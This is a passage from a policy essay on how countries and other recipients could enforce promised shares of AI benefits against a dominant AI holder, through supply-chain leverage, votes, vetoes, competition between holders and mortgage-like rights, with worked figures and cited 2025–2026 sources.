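The Dutch case is an imperfect test of leverage over AI benefits, because the Netherlands never threatened to stop deliveries and had less at stake than a country losing access to AI would. Still, later events fit the same pattern. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls. If they refused, American rules would cover any machine with even one American part. The Dutch government called the bill's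 reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In early December the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter of protest (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). *The Limits of Leverage* (guywj) argues that owning ASML has led others to push the Dutch around more.

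China has had more success. In April 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It announced much wider controls that October, then paused them after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, as part of a broad trade deal. In November 2026 it extended the pause only until 10 January, while talks continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The short extension lets China keep threatening to impose the controls. But China can withstand American retaliation and is itself a leading AI power, so its success is little guide to what a weaker supplier could do.

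*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds that a handful of economies have power over nearly all others, mostly because of their size. Losing $1 billion of trade a year would cost an economy as large as America's about 0.003% of its output, and one as large as Kenya's nearly 0.8%. Smaller states could improve their chances by acting together. In *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, Schenk (2026) proposes moving decisions on export controls from the Dutch government to the European Union, so that the whole bloc would share the cost of retaliation. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* also proposes agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response, and setting up a fund to compensate the companies that suffer. Both ideas would make a threat more believable, provided that 27 governments could agree on it.

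The poorest countries have much less to withhold. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and raised the metal's price by restricting exports in 2025, but AI data centres need little cobalt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves the Global South's bargaining power to further research.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

A country that stops supplying an input hurts the holder only until the holder finds a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) therefore measures a supplier's power by the holder's stocks and the time the holder would need to build new capacity, as well as by market share.

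In this example, a holder with no goodwill owes its suppliers $50 billion a year. If it defaults, they stop deliveries from the next year, which costs it $100 billion a year until it has a replacement. If each year's money is worth 90% of the previous year's, the payments it avoids by defaulting are worth $500 billion today.

| Years needed to replace the input | Present cost of losing it | Holder |
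|---|---|---|
| 2 | $171 billion | defaults |
| 5 | $369 billion | defaults |
| 8 | $513 billion | pays |
| 10 | $586 billion | pays |

The suppliers lose their leverage if the holder can replace what they supply in less than about eight years, even though each year without deliveries would still cost the holder twice what it owes. The table excludes the cost of developing the replacement, which could be tens of billions of dollars for EUV machines.

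Holders are already working on replacements. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine, though not yet a commercially useful one. Advanced AI could greatly speed up such work. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States cuts off trade after developing AI that can do all human work. Every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. But if output could then double every year, or even every week, the leader would soon recover, and it might consider the loss small compared with the dominance it would gain.

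### Votes and vetoes

Recipients could also elect the managers of the fund that receives the holder's money. Those managers would have a reason to spend it on the recipients, and to sue if it stopped coming. But electing them wouldn't force the holder to keep paying, and if the payments stopped, the fund would shrink however well they ran it.

A veto over the AI itself would be much stronger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which public AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could have development paused if the risk was unacceptable. With a similar power, recipients could insist that a holder pay what it owed before training a model that would free it from its suppliers.

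The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe would need the United States and China as members, and each government would have to enforce the pause on its own developers. If the US government refused, an institute in Nairobi could only object, and few poor countries have such an institute.

### A vote is a promise too

On one view, people who ask for decision rights instead of money are exchanging one unenforceable promise for another, because a holder that can ignore a debt can also ignore a vote. If nobody can make a company pay $488 billion, nobody can make it obey a resolution telling it to pay. Recipients might ask for a court to protect the vote, but the court would need protection too, and that would ultimately depend on whoever controls the police and the army, or the AI that has replaced them. Governments can also withdraw the vote itself, as France did to 2.8 million men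 in 1850, soon after restoring it.

The objection is correct about any right that works only if the AI's holder cooperates. An auditor needs the holder to open its books, and a voter needs it to accept the result. But a supplier can stop a shipment without the holder's cooperation, just as the English Crown's lenders could refuse the king another loan without his. Recipients can therefore judge a proposed power by asking what the holder would have to do for it to work. Powers that require nothing from the holder are the most secure, though the holder may still retaliate.

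Rights that do depend on the holder can be useful for a limited time. In late 2026 courts and parliaments can still make AI companies do things they dislike. A vote that worked for five more years could win land, cash or published model weights, which would be harder to take back than the vote. South Korea's farmers kept their land under governments they couldn't vote out. Forethought gives similar advice to "middle powers", advanced economies such as Britain and Japan that have influence over AI but are far behind the leaders. It expects their leverage to shrink the longer they wait. But recipients who act early have to settle before anyone knows which company will lead or how large the gains will be.

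Europe once hedged in this way against the United States, its ally for decades. The United States let everyone use its GPS satellites but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Doing the same for AI would be much harder, because a leading model needs replacing within months, while a satellite can work for over a decade.

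A vote can also help people act together. A company can pass off a missed payment as an accounting dispute, but it is hard to hide ignoring a public vote. Staff, soldiers and other companies would all learn of it at the same time, and each would know that the others had too. This helps only if the holder still needs some of them.

### When holders check one another

Recipients would need less power if several holders of advanced AI competed for them. Forethought describes AI systems advising German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. A single American developer could charge enough for the advice to take most of the gain. If several developers competed, the German companies might keep most of it, even if no one had promised them a share.

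States can play holders off against each other too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that countries with ties to both the United States and China gain "substantial but non-coercive power" from their position. Forethought goes further and proposes that middle powers threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States denies them its best AI. It admits that governments are far from considering this. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous for any country that relies on American protection.

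The alternative supplier has to be nearly as good. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, with leading American models on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models, with their safeguards turned off to measure their full ability, succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that could fall back on Kimi K3 would be worse off than with the best American model but far from helpless. China could restrict its future models, and then the fallback would stop improving.

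Holders might instead agree to exclude everyone else. Forethought considers a world of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, in which 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, and their fear of being excluded next would protect the weakest. But members of a bloc with a shared ideology might trust one another, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Forethought finds both possibilities convincing, so recipients can't rely on the holders' fear of one another.

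### What recipients might do with their power

Recipients with enough power to enforce a promise can usually extract more than was promised. Under the payment rule, a holder with no goodwill that expected a penalty worth $18 billion a year would pay a promised $10 billion. It would also pay $17 billion if the recipients demanded that and threatened the same penalty. The recipients have their own commitment problem, because they can't assure the holder that they will stop at $10 billion. A holder that foresees this may refuse to give them the power or to promise anything.

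Vetoes make the problem worse when many parties have one. If 190 countries each had a veto and each had an independent 1% chance of using it, only about 15% of decisions would pass. Any country could also sell its consent. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement is on hold until governments agree on one annex, even though they don't each have a veto over AI to bargain with.

Recipients might also delay safety decisions. People who receive a share of profits have a reason to want new models released quickly, and they might block a pause that reduced their income. A country might hold up an urgent security fix until it got a better deal. Letting recipients stop a release but not force one would prevent only some of these delays, since an AI developer sometimes has to release something to make people safer.

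Forethought lists further drawbacks of a world with many strong states. War becomes more likely, competition may push states to hand power to AI that nobody has made safe, and biological weapons become harder to control. It also lists benefits, including protection if one country's political system fails and more pressure on the leaders to slow down reckless development. It doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

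The power would usually belong to governments, which may not use it to benefit their people. If the rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea had each controlled a vital data centre, they would have had equal power over the holder, but far more of the money would have reached ordinary people in Oman.

### Rights no wider than a mortgage

Recipients could avoid many of these problems by asking for roughly the rights a bank has under a mortgage. They could inspect the holder's accounts and, if an independent arbitrator found that the holder had missed a payment, collect the debt from assets named in advance. They would have no say over which models the holder built or when it released them, so they couldn't delay a safety decision or sell their consent to a new model. Because the arbitrator would cap what they could take, they also couldn't demand $17 billion when the holder owed $10 billion.

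The cap would have to let the arbitrator award more than the debt itself, so that refusing to pay is unprofitable. That leaves a little room for extortion, but much less than a chip supplier has when it threatens to stop all deliveries.

A mortgage also stops the borrower from demolishing the house, and this protection is much harder to copy. Recipients could reasonably forbid the holder to move the named data centres or dilute the fund's stake. But the act most likely to destroy their security is training a model that leaves the holder needing no one else. The power to forbid that would give recipients a veto over AI after all, with its drawbacks, but without it their rights may fail just when they are owed the most.

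Neither kind of right would protect recipients against a holder with a decisive strategic advantage. The holder could take back its data centres, replace its suppliers, and ignore both the arbitrator and any veto. Recipients would then depend on its goodwill, or on AI that refused to help it cheat them.

Patell and Guest write that it is "deeply uncertain" whether anyone can gain such an advantage. Forethought thinks a country could do so by economic growth alone, but probably only if it first had more than half of world output and then made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The United States now has about a quarter. To prevent copying, its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, and other countries would notice.

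Many loan contracts let lenders act on a warning like that by demanding the whole debt at once if the borrower does something that makes repayment doubtful, such as selling its main business. A benefit-sharing contract could make all future payments due as soon as the holder's government stopped its companies from selling advanced AI abroad. At the discount rate used above, a promise of $10 billion a year would become a single debt of $100 billion. The recipients would claim it while the holder still had foreign data centres to lose and foreign suppliers to pay. But a government might restrict exports for an honest reason, as the United States apparently did in June 2026 over fears of cyberattacks, so the contract would have to distinguish a three-week precaution from the start of an attempt to dominate.
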